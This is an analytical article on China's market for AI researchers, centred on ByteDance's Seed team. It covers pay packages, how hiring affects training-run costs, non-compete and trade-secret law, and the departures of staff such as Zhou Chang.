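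Both work closely with Peking University students and may overestimate how much these students differ from others. Ba Ran, a vice-president of the recruitment company Liepin, told 中国新闻周刊 that employers now cared less about degrees than about work on large models, AI agents and open-source software. Zhou's team included a second-year undergraduate with no experience of training large models. Moonshot AI took on a 16-year-old, Chen Guangyu, who became joint first author of a paper on model design.

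But students need chips and data to get that experience, and companies have far more of both than most universities. As an intern, Zhou could use more than a hundred Nvidia H20 chips at once, and wrote four of six published papers during internships. Students at leading universities get these internships more easily, so an employer who ignores degrees may still hire mostly from those universities. Caixin Global (2025) reported in August that technology companies were asking for both ever higher qualifications and substantial internship experience, which shut out many graduates.

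Companies have started looking for talent even earlier. Tencent runs camps for 13- to 18-year-olds, and a non-profit centre that ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming helped set up takes on 30 teenagers a year for full-time research, according to Drecksler. The carmaker Geely has a programme for school leavers that pays up to 300,000 yuan a year (about $44,500) and sets no minimum score in the university entrance exam. These schemes let some young people bypass the elite universities, but places are few.

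The highest salaries may not last long either. Yang said that doctoral graduates from Peking and Tsinghua universities are now replacing the previous generation of specialists, and that cleverer newcomers could replace these graduates in a couple of years. A graduate who earns 6 million yuan a year for two years, then an ordinary researcher's 2.5 million for the next three, would average 3.9 million a year.

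### Will the shortage last?

Yang expects AI talent to be less scarce in five years because universities will produce more graduates, model companies will train more of their own people, and the industry may reach a limit to its growth. The supply is increasing. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, said in The Star's *China’s orchard of AI, chip grads now ripe for the pickin’* (2025) that China was producing young people with AI degrees at about five times the American rate.

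There are also early signs that demand has a limit. Allen told Tech星球 that job openings in general foundation models had fallen noticeably in 2026, and that only about ten organisations in China could steadily fund the first and most expensive stage of training. Demand was growing for video generation, robotics and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. Many foundation-model researchers could keep their pay high for a while by moving to these fields.

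The consulting firm McKinsey is more pessimistic and estimates that China could be short of 5 million AI workers by 2030, according to Drecksler. A number that large must include many people who use or adapt AI systems rather than train the biggest ones, so McKinsey and Yang may both be right about different jobs. Yang also thinks companies will keep needing the best researchers. If so, a larger supply of graduates would hold down packages of 2 million to 3 million yuan long before it affected those above 10 million.

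## Why would a company pay so much for one researcher?

A company that trains large AI models spends far more on computing than on the people who direct it. A researcher who uses that computing well can save an employer more than even a very large pay package costs. But this reasoning depends on researchers doing as well at the new company as they did at the old one, and on the new employer being able to tell whose work made the old company successful.

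### A few hundred candidates

A headhunter called York told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Pretraining is the costly first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text or other data. A ByteDance recruiter said the company's list had a few hundred names when it began to pursue core researchers in 2024.

York's number is plausible, though recruiters may exaggerate. It would mean about 20 people at each of the roughly ten organisations that Allen counts as able to fund pretraining steadily. That is close to the 10 to 20 highly paid specialists that 智能涌现 reported at each large company.

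Experienced researchers are scarce partly because few people get the chance to learn the work. People learn to train a model on thousands of chips by doing it, but few companies have that many, and each run needs only a few people in charge. Liu Yu, a former research director at the AI company SenseTime, had used more than 4,000 chips by 2024, when even people who had worked with 1,000 were scarce. When he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away.

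### The recipe

Researchers call the knowledge behind a successful model its "recipe". It includes the size of the model, the proportions of different kinds of data, the course of training and many small tricks. A company can read about some of this in its rivals' papers, but it is much harder to learn from them which experiments failed, why, and what the team tried next. 智能涌现 compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where companies could not fully describe their manufacturing know-how in patents.

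A researcher who knows even part of what worked at another company can save a team months of testing. Suppose the team has to make five decisions with four options each, and the best choice in one depends on the others. It would have 1,024 combinations to test, but only 16 if the new hire already knew the right answer to three of the five. Real decisions are messier, and what worked at the old company may be wrong for different chips or data.

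Some employers try to reproduce a rival's whole method by hiring people who know it. An insider at a large model company told 智能涌现 that the company was modelling its data work on ByteDance's, hiring for one matching post after another and doubling recruits' pay. The article does not name the company, but the account lends some support to the report of Tencent's doubled offers. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the startup Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, moved to Moonshot AI in 2026 and is listed as an author on the report for its K3 model. Cheng mainly worked on K3's agentic coding, an area in which Zhipu was strong.

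A recipe loses value as it spreads. Candidates sometimes describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a rival may learn part of a recipe without hiring anyone. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) argues that a company's economic exposure to AI depends partly on its place in the network of job moves, which spread unwritten knowledge. The evidence is indirect because profiles show where people worked, not what they knew. But if the argument is right, a company that buys a recipe gets a head start that shrinks as other people change jobs.

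### Pay against the cost of computing

Yang Ling of Peking University told Peng that one experiment uses from several hundred to several thousand chips and can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan. Yang thought ByteDance would lose nothing by paying some core researchers 20 million yuan a year (about $3 million), because a top researcher avoids several useless experiments. 智能涌现 put the cost of a complete experiment on a very large model at tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million.

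If a failed run costs 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million), a researcher on 20 million breaks even by preventing 0.4 failed runs a year, or two in five years. The result depends heavily on the cost of a run:

| Cost of a failed run | Failed runs to prevent each year to cover 20 million yuan |
|---|---|
| 5 million yuan | 4 |
| 20 million yuan | 1 |
| 50 million yuan | 0.4 |
| 100 million yuan | 0.2 |

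The company would have to pay somebody to do the job anyway. If an ordinary researcher would do it for 2.5 million yuan, the star costs only 17.5 million more, and has to prevent 0.35 more failures a year to justify the difference. But a failed run is rarely a total loss, because the team learns from it. If those lessons were worth half of the 50 million yuan that a failed run costs, the star would have to prevent 0.7 more failures a year. An employer can't directly check how many failures a researcher has prevented, because there is no record of them.

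It is easier to estimate the value of engineers who make chips work more efficiently. The startup founder Peng quoted under a pseudonym said Alibaba's Qwen project had several hundred thousand AI chips, an investment of nearly $10 billion. If the chips last five years, they cost about 13.5 billion yuan a year. An engineer paid 5 million yuan a year would cover that pay by making the chips 0.04% more productive.

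Twenty researchers paid 20 million yuan each would cost 400 million yuan a year (about $59 million). That is 0.2% of the 200 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, though newer reports have superseded that figure. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 9 May 2026) reported that the company had raised its planned spending from an initial 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive.

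Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) said the company was discussing more than twice that. ByteDance had still not decided in August, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) ("ByteDance gets huge bank loan of more than $30 billion"), which added that the company had discussed $100 billion for 2027.

| Reported capital spending | In yuan | Share that would pay for the 20 researchers |
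|---|---|---|
| First plan for 2026 | 160 billion | 0.25% |
| Plan in early May 2026 | More than 200 billion | Just under 0.2% |
| Upper limit under discussion from late May | About 472 billion | 0.08% |
| Possible figure for 2027 | About 674 billion | 0.06% |

In September, ByteDance had nearly completed a $29.6 billion loan at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* ("Banks scramble to lend: is ByteDance borrowing nearly 200 billion for AI?"). It had paid 0.85 points on earlier loans abroad. The lower margin saves about $50 million a year on a loan of this size, enough to pay 17 of the 20 researchers.

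These comparisons show that ByteDance can afford such pay, but not whether it is worthwhile. Any other expense of 400 million yuan would also be 0.2% of 200 billion. Much of the computing is used to answer users' questions rather than train models, so the researchers may influence only part of it. If a tenth of the 200 billion goes to training, their pay equals 2% of the spending they direct. ByteDance also has less money to spare than before. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported a single-digit percentage fall in profit in the first half of 2026.

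Good researchers can't make up for a lack of chips. DeepSeek has some of China's most sought-after staff, yet its founder said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). The same researcher may therefore be worth more to ByteDance than to DeepSeek.

### Rosen's theory of superstars

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the American economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in ability can lead to very large differences in pay. His theory applies where customers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and where one person can serve a huge market at little extra cost. Suppose a million listeners each buy one record for $10, and 90% of them choose a singer who is only slightly better than a rival. The better singer's records bring in $9 million and the rival's $1 million.

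Scheuer and Werning (2015) describe the theory as one of matching, in which better workers end up in better jobs. This description suits AI research well. Suppose researcher A can save 5% of a training budget and researcher B can save 4%. A is worth 1 million yuan more than B to a company with a training budget of 100 million yuan, and 100 million yuan more to a company with a budget of 10 billion.

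The company does not have to pay A the whole amount. If its biggest rival has a budget of 5 billion, the rival would offer A up to 50 million more than B, and the larger company only has to beat that. A's pay can therefore rise just because a rival buys more chips, even if A's work does not improve. Tencent nearly tripled its capital spending in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so by this logic researchers at ByteDance became more expensive even if they never spoke to Tencent.

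American data fit this pattern. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to employment records over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, researchers increasingly joined large, established companies. These companies can apply one person's work to more computing power and more customers, although they may also just have more money.

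AI research differs from singing in several ways. Listeners can hear who is singing, but users and rival employers cannot easily tell what one researcher contributed to a model made by a hundred. Every chatbot answer uses computing power, while selling another copy of a recording costs almost nothing. Users also have not flocked to the best model, though the theory suggests they would. Doubao led in users but not in quality, probably because ByteDance already had a huge audience for its other apps.

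### What happens when stars move

Professionals often assume that they can take their talent anywhere. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School, writing in IESE Insight, gives the example of a star at Goldman Sachs who moves to Morgan Stanley and supposedly performs just as well. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) tested that belief on Wall Street analysts, who research companies for investors. An earlier version with the same title (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) says the data covered 1988 to 1996.

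| Star analyst's move | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| All moves taken together | Fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years |
| To a weaker firm, or without teammates | Fell most |
| To an equally capable firm | Fell for two years |
| To a stronger firm, or with teammates | No significant fall |

The stock market also reacted worse when a firm hired a star from a more capable competitor than from an equal or weaker one. This finding counts against Tencent's hiring, because Tencent was behind ByteDance in AI when it recruited from Seed and behind OpenAI when it hired Yao. But Tencent probably hired almost 30 people from Seed, and any who had worked together could bring part of their old team's way of working.

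The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* reviews similar findings from other fields. At British law firms between 2000 and 2017, practice areas that hired a star did worse on average in the following year than those that did not. Another study of analysts found that a star's new colleagues did worse too, especially the lower-ranked ones, perhaps because the star took up resources and attention. In American football, wide receivers, who depend on complicated plans with teammates, did worse after changing teams, but punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not.

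A researcher who leads a training run depends on colleagues, on software such as ByteDance's veRL and on how quickly the company hands out chips. But the researcher also brings a new employer a recipe for training models, whereas an analyst who changes banks often covers the same companies for the same clients and brings little that the new bank could not find out itself. The researcher's new employer may therefore gain a great deal in the first few months, even if the researcher's later work is worse.

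A company can also profit from a hire whose performance falls after the move, if the pay is low enough. Suppose a researcher saved the old employer 60 million yuan a year, and the new employer pays 20 million a year. If the savings drop by half after the move, the new employer still gains 10 million a year. It loses money only if they drop by more than two-thirds.

The Economist thinks hiring stars may work better in AI than elsewhere, because a few people with advanced knowledge can have a very large effect and there are fewer existing employees to disappoint. There is little direct evidence yet. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that researchers who leave universities for industry publish less and patent more. But companies often want results kept secret, so a drop in published papers can't show whether someone's work got worse. Moving from a university to a company is also different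 from moving between rival companies.

### Zhou Chang and Seedance

智能涌现 presents Zhou Chang as a hire who was worth the money. Zhou spent seven years at Alibaba, where he was technical lead of the Qwen models, and joined ByteDance's Seed in September or October 2024, according to a profile by Tech Buzz China (2026). ByteDance paid him a package of at least about 10 million yuan a year (about $1.5 million). 智能涌现 says Zhou quickly helped the company make a breakthrough in models that handle images and video, which became the foundation of the successful video model Seedance.

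The dates make that account doubtful. Zhou took over image and video generation only in July 2025, when his predecessor, Yang Jianchao, announced a break, according to a report from The Paper reprinted by 东方财富网, *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* ("Has Seedance's research leader Zhou Chang left?", 2026). *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which ByteDance had published a month earlier, credits about 90 people for the first Seedance, including Yang and Zeng Yan but not Zhou.

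Zeng gets most of the credit in *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* ("Zeng Yan's new paper is ByteDance's '10 trillion' road map"), on TMTPost's Chinese site, 钛媒体. She joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021 and took part in PixelDance, the 2024 project that Seedance grew out of. Zhou wanted one model that could both understand and generate images. The clearest result of that plan was Seedream 5.0 Lite, an image model whose output ByteDance itself thought could be more realistic. Seedance 2.0, the version that made headlines in February 2026, took a different approach and generated picture and sound together.

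钛媒体 relies on unnamed people at Seed and clearly prefers Zeng's approach, so it may give Zhou too little credit. But it also reports a decision that Zhou probably influenced. At the end of 2025, Zeng wanted the next video model to have at least 200 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer. At the formal review, Zhou and the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui, both backed Zeng. With the same data, a model twice as large needs roughly twice as much computing to train, and companies want experienced leaders to make such expensive choices.

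The team also lasted longer than any one leader. *Seedance 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 authors, and at least 25 of those names also appear in the first paper. Zhou very probably helped as a manager from July 2025. He may also have helped indirectly before that, since models that interpret video can label the clips used to train a video generator. But he inherited a working team and much of its technology.

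Zhou also brought more than a dozen former colleagues from Alibaba, 钛媒体 reported. Wall Street's stars kept up their performance after moving with colleagues like this, but hiring a group is more expensive. If 12 colleagues earned 2.5 million yuan each, Zhou and the group would cost about 40 million yuan a year, four times as much as Zhou alone.

Zhou worked at ByteDance for about two years. On 26 October 2026 a person close to the company denied that he had left, but five days later 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向Physical AI，获头部美元基金支持* (2026) ("Seed leader Zhou Chang leaves to start a physical AI company with backing from a leading dollar fund") relayed a report that he had. By the estimate above, the group would have cost 80 million yuan over two years. Preventing two failed runs at 50 million yuan each would have more than covered that, regardless of who deserves credit for Seedance.

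### Bidding wars and overpaying

A hire can benefit one company even if the bidding as a whole achieves little. Suppose two rivals each employ ten researchers on 5 million yuan each. Each company offers to double the pay of the other's staff, and each matches the other's offer. Both now pay 100 million yuan instead of 50 million for the same researchers. Neither can easily stop, because a company that refused to match would lose its staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes something similar in the United States, where top researchers keep moving between the same leading labs despite enormous pay.

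A researcher who changes companies may do better work with more chips or a better team, and can bring knowledge that improves the new employer's models. Some of the people ByteDance and Tencent hired came from Google and OpenAI, so the Chinese companies were not just exchanging staff. High pay also encourages students to enter the field. However, most of these benefits go to researchers, users and the industry as a whole, not to the company that pays for the hire.

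Some companies pay partly to weaken a competitor. An insider told 智能涌现 that a large company had identified a rival's ten most important people and approached them all. It encouraged those who would not join to start their own businesses, and offered to find them investors. This works less well against ByteDance. An employee there said that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important fields, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. The arrangement requires ByteDance to employ more people than it otherwise would.

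The company may also overestimate the researcher's value. Suppose a researcher is worth 20 million yuan a year, and five companies estimate the value at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 million. Their average is right, but the company with the highest estimate wins and has to pay at least 25 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse when outsiders can't tell a researcher's work from the team's, and the conflicting accounts of Zhou and Zeng show how hard that is even afterwards.

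In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) asks how far talent is scarce and how far it is just hard to discover. He notes that even mediocre workers can earn far more than it would take to keep them in the job. Suppose one in ten untested researchers could lead a large training run, and each trial costs 50 million yuan. Finding one leader would cost 500 million yuan on average, and a rival could then hire that person away. Companies therefore prefer to bid for the few who have already had a chance to lead, even if better researchers are still waiting for one. Zeng's rise suggests that ByteDance might sometimes do better to give its own young researchers that chance.

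Employers can limit their losses on a bad hire by paying mostly in options that vest over several years. If someone on a package of 80 million yuan over four years, three-quarters of it in options, leaves after one year, the company has paid 5 million in cash and a quarter of the options, worth 15 million if the share price hasn't changed. It keeps the other 60 million. This protects ByteDance only if it notices a bad hire and acts before the rest of the options vest.

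## What stops a researcher from taking knowledge to a rival?

Chinese law lets a company bar a departing researcher from working for competitors for up to two years if it pays them, and lets it sue anyone who takes its trade secrets. But a rival may offer enough to make breaking the ban worth the penalty, and it is hard to prove that the rival used what a new employee remembered to build a model.

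### Non-compete agreements

Articles 23 and 24 of China's Labour Contract Law govern non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025), such an agreement can bind only senior managers, senior technical staff and other people with a duty of confidentiality. A researcher who knows how Seed trains its models would very probably fall into one of these groups. The agreement must state what the ban covers, where it applies and how long it lasts, which can be no more than two years.

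The ban can cover any employer that makes or sells the same kind of product. It can also stop people from starting such a business, as the accounting firm Kaizen CPA explains.

In return, the employer must pay the former employee every month while the ban lasts. It can't claim that the person's old salary already included this money. If the two sides have not agreed on an amount, it is 30% of the employee's average monthly salary over the last 12 months of the job, according to Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025). Some provinces set a higher rate. Jiangsu requires at least a third, the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *Non-competition agreement under Chinese employment law regime* (2023).

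If an employer fails to pay compensation for a non-compete, the employee is free to compete, according to Harris Sliwoski's *China Employee Non-Compete Agreements*. The law firm network L&E Global notes that an employer can also cancel the non-compete early, but must pay three more months of compensation if the employee asks for it. A company can therefore impose a non-compete first and decide later whether it is worth the money.

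### What a ban costs each side

Take a researcher with a total package of 2.5 million yuan a year, of which 1.2 million is salary. The default payment would be 30,000 yuan a month, or 720,000 over two years (about $107,000). A rival offers to double the package to 5 million yuan a year. If the researcher waits out the ban in a university job that pays 600,000 a year, the choices look like this:

| Researcher's choice | Income over two years |
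|---|---|
| Stay | 5 million yuan |
| Leave, observe the ban and do not work | 0.72 million |
| Leave, observe the ban and work at the university | 1.92 million |
| Join the rival at once and pay 3 million yuan for breach of contract | 7 million |
| Join the rival with no ban in force | 10 million |

These sums leave out tax and any unvested shares the researcher would lose. The payment is calculated here as 30% of salary alone. If the 30% applies to the whole package, the payment over two years comes to 1.5 million yuan, still far below the rival's offer.

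The ban gives researchers who intend to obey it a strong reason to stay. For others, the penalty matters more than the monthly payment. In this example, the researcher does better by staying only if the penalty exceeds 5 million yuan, nearly seven times the compensation for the whole ban. Mayer Brown (2024), an international law firm, says Chinese law sets no maximum for an agreed penalty but requires it to be reasonable. A court might well reduce one that large. The rival could also pay the penalty for the researcher, although the old employer might still ask a court to enforce the rest of the ban.

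Bans on joining competitors cost an employer little. Enforcing them on 100 former researchers at 360,000 yuan each a year would cost 36 million yuan (about $5.3 million) annually, less than one failed training run at 50 million yuan. That gives a company a reason to use bans widely, including on people who know little of value.

Employers have difficulty checking whether former employees obey their contracts. Taylor Wessing recommends that the contract require former employees to report their new work regularly, with supporting documents, and says the employer can make payment depend on those reports. Well-known researchers are easier to track because their names appear on papers and they often announce their moves, as Pang Tianyu did when he joined Tencent. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running could change employers while attracting much less attention.

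### Trade secrets and personal skill

Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a non-compete agreement. In China it protects technical and business information if the information is not public, has commercial value and its owner has taken steps to keep it confidential. A file with the exact proportions of a model's training data could qualify if the company restricts access to it. So could unpublished training code or a record of failed experiments.

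A researcher's general skill is not a trade secret, but the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone at ByteDance learns that a model reasons better when 30% of its training data is computer code. That figure might be a secret, but any good researcher could know from published work that code helps with reasoning. At a new company, the researcher might suggest trying 25%, 30% and 35%, and the team would soon find the best figure through its own experiments. It would be hard to show whether the suggestion came from ByteDance's secret or from the researcher's own judgement.

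Knowledge of what failed leaves even less evidence. If a researcher remembers that a method wasted three months at ByteDance, the new team can avoid it, and a court has no copied code or suspicious experiment to examine. 氪研社 similarly says that at Seed, the reasons for cleaning data a certain way or abandoning an approach often exist only in people's heads.

An employer can rarely tell from a rival's finished model whether a former employee took knowledge there. Two models can behave alike because their makers read the same papers, and a company that keeps its training data private does not have to show rivals how it chose that data. The old employer usually needs proof from inside the new one, or records showing that the employee copied something before leaving.

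Companies still bring trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. Lawyers attribute this to competition for AI engineers and the weakness of other intellectual property protection, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

### The cases at ByteDance

Around 1 September 2026, Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued a former employee for allegedly stealing technical secrets. The following day, 氪研社 wrote that some accounts had at one point named Tencent as the person's next employer, though this does not mean that ByteDance accused Tencent of anything. 氪研社 described the suit as a reminder to departing employees of what they may not take, and contrasted it with the increase in the price of Doubao shares announced a day earlier. The reminder was 氪研社's own interpretation, and its commentary quoted no statement from ByteDance and did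 not identify the employee or the technology.

The notices of ByteDance's discipline committee are better evidence of what the company punishes. The figures below cover violations of all kinds, many of them unrelated to AI.

| Notice | Period | Dismissed | Referred to the judicial authorities | Civil action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Probably October to December 2025 | 65 people | 7 people | 12 lawsuits |
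| June 2026 | January to March 2026 | 80 people | Not reported | At least 2 people sued |
| September 2026 | April to June 2026 | 114 people | 8 people | 6 people sued |

The March figures come from the technology news site DoNews. The June notice, as reported in National Business Daily's *字节跳动通报* (2026) ("ByteDance notice"), said 45 of the 80 dismissals involved information security. In one case, a person had lent an account on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, to a former colleague, who had joined a company in the same industry and kept downloading confidential material. ByteDance sued both, took away some of their options and put them on an industry blacklist.

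In the same notice, ByteDance described four outside HR contractors who had looked up large amounts of information about its staff and sent it out of the company to help recruiters. ByteDance removed them and said it would take legal action against them. A list of who works on what can be almost as useful to a rival as a technical document, because it shows which people to recruit.

The September notice included leaks to other companies in the industry, both through messaging apps and in person. According to 中新经纬's *字节通报二季度违规案例* (2026) ("ByteDance reports second-quarter violations"), an employee on a business team used an AI tool to turn internal information into more than a hundred documents, then saved them to a personal account. The employee also copied an internal code base, although the team had stressed the confidentiality rules for people about to leave. ByteDance dismissed the employee,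 named them publicly and imposed a financial penalty.

All these cases left evidence, such as a login, a download or a message. None involved someone who had only remembered a method, and neither report says that the people worked on AI models. The rise from 65 dismissals to 114 may be due to more violations or stricter enforcement.

ByteDance's best-known lawsuit against a member of its AI staff was about sabotage. In 2024 the company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for tampering with code and disrupting colleagues' model training. It then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million) and an apology. In October 2026 Tian admitted on a podcast that he had interfered with a colleague's programs, but denied that he did it to get more computing power, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* ("Dismissed ByteDance intern's company valued at $200 million as accounts of the sabotage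 differ", 2026).

The two sides also disagree about the damage. ByteDance said in 2024 that its official projects were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). In a document, people who say they witnessed the events claim that the interference affected an important video project for four months.

The first court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), a sixteenth of what it had asked for, and took away Tian's internship pay, according to 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026) ("Statement from the sabotaged side circulates"). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company. If a proven disruption brings so small an award, damages are unlikely to deter a researcher whom a rival has offered millions of yuan a year.

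### How rivals recruit, and how ByteDance prepares

Copying ByteDance's data work post by post, as an insider described to 智能涌现, is hard to stop in court. For example, a rival could hire six ByteDance employees who each know one part of a system for preparing training data, give them matching jobs, and rebuild most of the system without any of them taking a file. ByteDance would have to show which secret each person used, and each might have contributed only ordinary experience. Mayer Brown also says that Chinese labour law does not mention non-solicitation clauses, promises not to approach an old employer's customers or staff.

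Employees can also pass on knowledge before they leave, in job interviews, which 智能涌现 calls the most frequent channel for leaks of technical details. A non-compete agreement does not cover interviews because it takes effect only when the job ends. A duty of confidentiality applies during the interview, but to enforce it, the employer would have to find out what the candidate said.

Some recruiters try to give candidates less time to reconsider. One AI company offered new hires a signing bonus of three months' pay if they started within a week, two months' pay if they started within two weeks, and nothing if they took more than three weeks. Headhunters phoned an employee of a listed AI startup during working hours to talk about its falling share price and the strain of the job. A startup with ties to a university won a doctoral student from a competitor by offering a teaching post.

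The company that tried to hire a competitor's ten most important people, or turn them into founders, named Seed as an example target. Venture capitalists do something similar for themselves, which they call "round minus one" investing. They encourage ByteDance staff to leave, then help them assemble a team and raise their first funding before a company exists.

An investor told 智能涌现 that options can retain people whom a rival might hire, but not those who really want to start a company. Human resources departments worried less about founders, who at least would not strengthen a competitor. That may be shortsighted, since DoNews reported in April 2026 that more than 30 AI companies started by former ByteDance staff had raised money and were competing with ByteDance.

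A non-compete agreement can also cover founders, but it is not always clear what counts as the same kind of business. Zhou Chang took over Seed's robotics team, according to DoNews, and later left to start a company in physical AI, the use of AI in machines such as robots. If Zhou had signed such an agreement, ByteDance could argue that the two businesses compete. ByteDance would find it much harder to stop a founder who left Seed to make hospital software.

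ByteDance has duplicate teams in core areas, so it can continue the work if a competitor hires one of them. But the duplicates don't keep the departing team's knowledge from the competitor, and they increase the number of people who know the methods. Duplicating a team of 30 ordinary researchers on 2.5 million yuan each would cost 75 million yuan a year (about $11 million), while paying 30 former researchers to observe a non-compete ban would cost 10.8 million yuan. The second team is still the better protection against the sudden loss of a team, and it produces its own research.

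A headhunter who works with several companies says ByteDance recruits steadily, whether or not it has vacancies. Tencent hires intensively when it is building a team. A steady supply of candidates makes it easier for ByteDance to replace the people it loses.

Some researchers stay for reasons that have little to do with law or pay. A rival offered one ByteDance researcher a senior post covering both image understanding and part of a visual model. The researcher thought nobody could do either properly in a combined role, and told the rival's recruiters to call again once their company had fixed its organisation.

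### Should companies be able to restrain researchers?

The case for restraints starts with the cost of experiments. Suppose ByteDance spends 50 million yuan to learn that a training method fails, and nine rivals would each have run the same experiment. If a departing researcher tells them all, the industry saves 450 million yuan. But ByteDance has paid the whole cost of the result, and may be less willing to fund the next experiment. It might also tell each employee less, which would slow its own research.

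So far there is little sign that departures have discouraged ByteDance from investing. It repeatedly raised its spending plans in 2026, even as Tencent was hiring from Seed. Most of that money goes to chips and data centres, so it is an imperfect measure of research investment. But ByteDance would probably not buy so many more chips to run experiments if it feared losing all the benefit of those experiments.

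The cost to researchers is clearer. The researcher who went from 1 million yuan to 3 million by changing employers could not have done so while obeying a ban. Bans can also hold down the pay of people who stay, because an employer does not have to match an outside offer of 5 million yuan if the employee cannot accept it for two years.

Other companies also lose, because ideas spread more slowly. 智能涌现 compares AI companies to restaurants whose best chefs change jobs, so that no restaurant keeps its lead for long but the food improves everywhere.

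According to CBL Translations, which translates Chinese legal texts, Chinese law accepts protecting trade secrets as a legitimate purpose for a non-compete agreement, but not gaining a "monopsony", the power of a dominant buyer of labour. L&E Global reports that courts and legislators have recently begun to look more closely at whether individual bans are reasonable.

ByteDance published Seedance 1.0 in June 2025 and had a very different successor by February 2026. At that pace, a two-year ban would keep a video researcher out for three generations of models, and much of what the researcher knew would be out of date well before the ban ended. A six-month ban at full salary would protect the newest methods. It would cost ByteDance 600,000 yuan for the researcher in the earlier example, less than the 720,000 it would pay for two years at the default rate.

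## Did higher pay keep staff and improve the models?

Senior researchers kept leaving ByteDance's Seed team in 2026, and the company delayed its main language model by more than three months. Neither fact shows that the raises failed, because the most widely quoted count of departures mostly covers the time before the raises, and ByteDance and Tencent changed much more than pay in 2026.

### The 70 departures

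The count, which Tech星球 credits to Jiemian, is that about 70 technical staff left Seed in a year. DoNews' *字节Seed* ("ByteDance Seed"), a list of headlines, has it on 10 April 2026, and KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* followed three days later. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) was still using it in December. Most outlets wrote only "the past year", so each new article seems to describe a later period:

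| Published | Outlet | Departures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | DoNews | More than 70 | The past year |
| 13 April 2026 | KrASIA | About 70 | The past year |
| September 2026 | 智能涌现 | Nearly 70 | 2025 |
| 27 November 2026 | Tech星球 | Nearly 70 | The past year |
| 1 December 2026 | ChinaTechNews | Nearly 70 | The past year |

If 智能涌现 has the right period, almost all of the 70 people left before ByteDance's email of 19 December 2025. If the year instead ran to 10 April and the departures were evenly spread, about 21 left after the email, and some of them had probably accepted new jobs before they knew about the raises. Someone who read only the December article would wrongly think that all 70 had left since the raises.

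The departures are a likely cause of the raises. 智能涌现 suggests they prompted both the December measures and the later improvements to Doubao shares. None of the five outlets gives a count of departures that starts after the raises.

If Seed had roughly 1,000 people, 70 departures in a year would be 7% of its staff. But 雷峰网 gave that headcount in December 2026, and the team may have been smaller in 2025. With 700 people, the rate would have been 10%. 智能涌现 also describes the 70 as *core* technical staff. If they came from a core group of 300, ByteDance would have lost 23% of that group.

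### Departures since the raises

At least four well-known researchers left Seed between June and November 2026:

- Gu Quanquan announced in June that he had left after three years. Some reports called him the head of Seed's pretraining and AI drug research. A person at Seed said he had worked on both but led neither, according to 鞭牛士's *字节Seed人士回应顾全全离职* (2026) ("Seed source responds to Gu Quanquan's departure").
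- Huang Wenhao, who led model evaluation, had left by October.
- Zhou Chang reportedly left in October to start a company.
- Cai Tianle, a researcher with a doctorate from Princeton, left after about a year and a half, according to DoNews' *字节Seed研究员蔡天乐离职* ("Seed researcher Cai Tianle leaves").

For comparison, *Meta and ByteDance Escalate AI Talent War in Silicon Valley* (Zhang, 2025) cites a count of at least seven departures from Seed in the first eleven months of 2025. The 2026 list is probably incomplete, because four more people from Seed were at Tencent by July 2026, and some may have left after the raises. The named cases show no clear rise or fall in departures, and they depend on which researchers journalists find interesting.

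Some of ByteDance's incentives to stay also weaken over time. Zhang's article describes an option grant for Seed staff that vests monthly over 18 months. If vesting began around October 2025, a recipient who left a year later would have given up only the unvested third.

Staff can also leave because they are laid off. In September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relayed a LatePost report that ByteDance was cutting a Doubao team of roughly 50 people by about half. The next day, ByteDance denied that it had laid off staff or halved the team.

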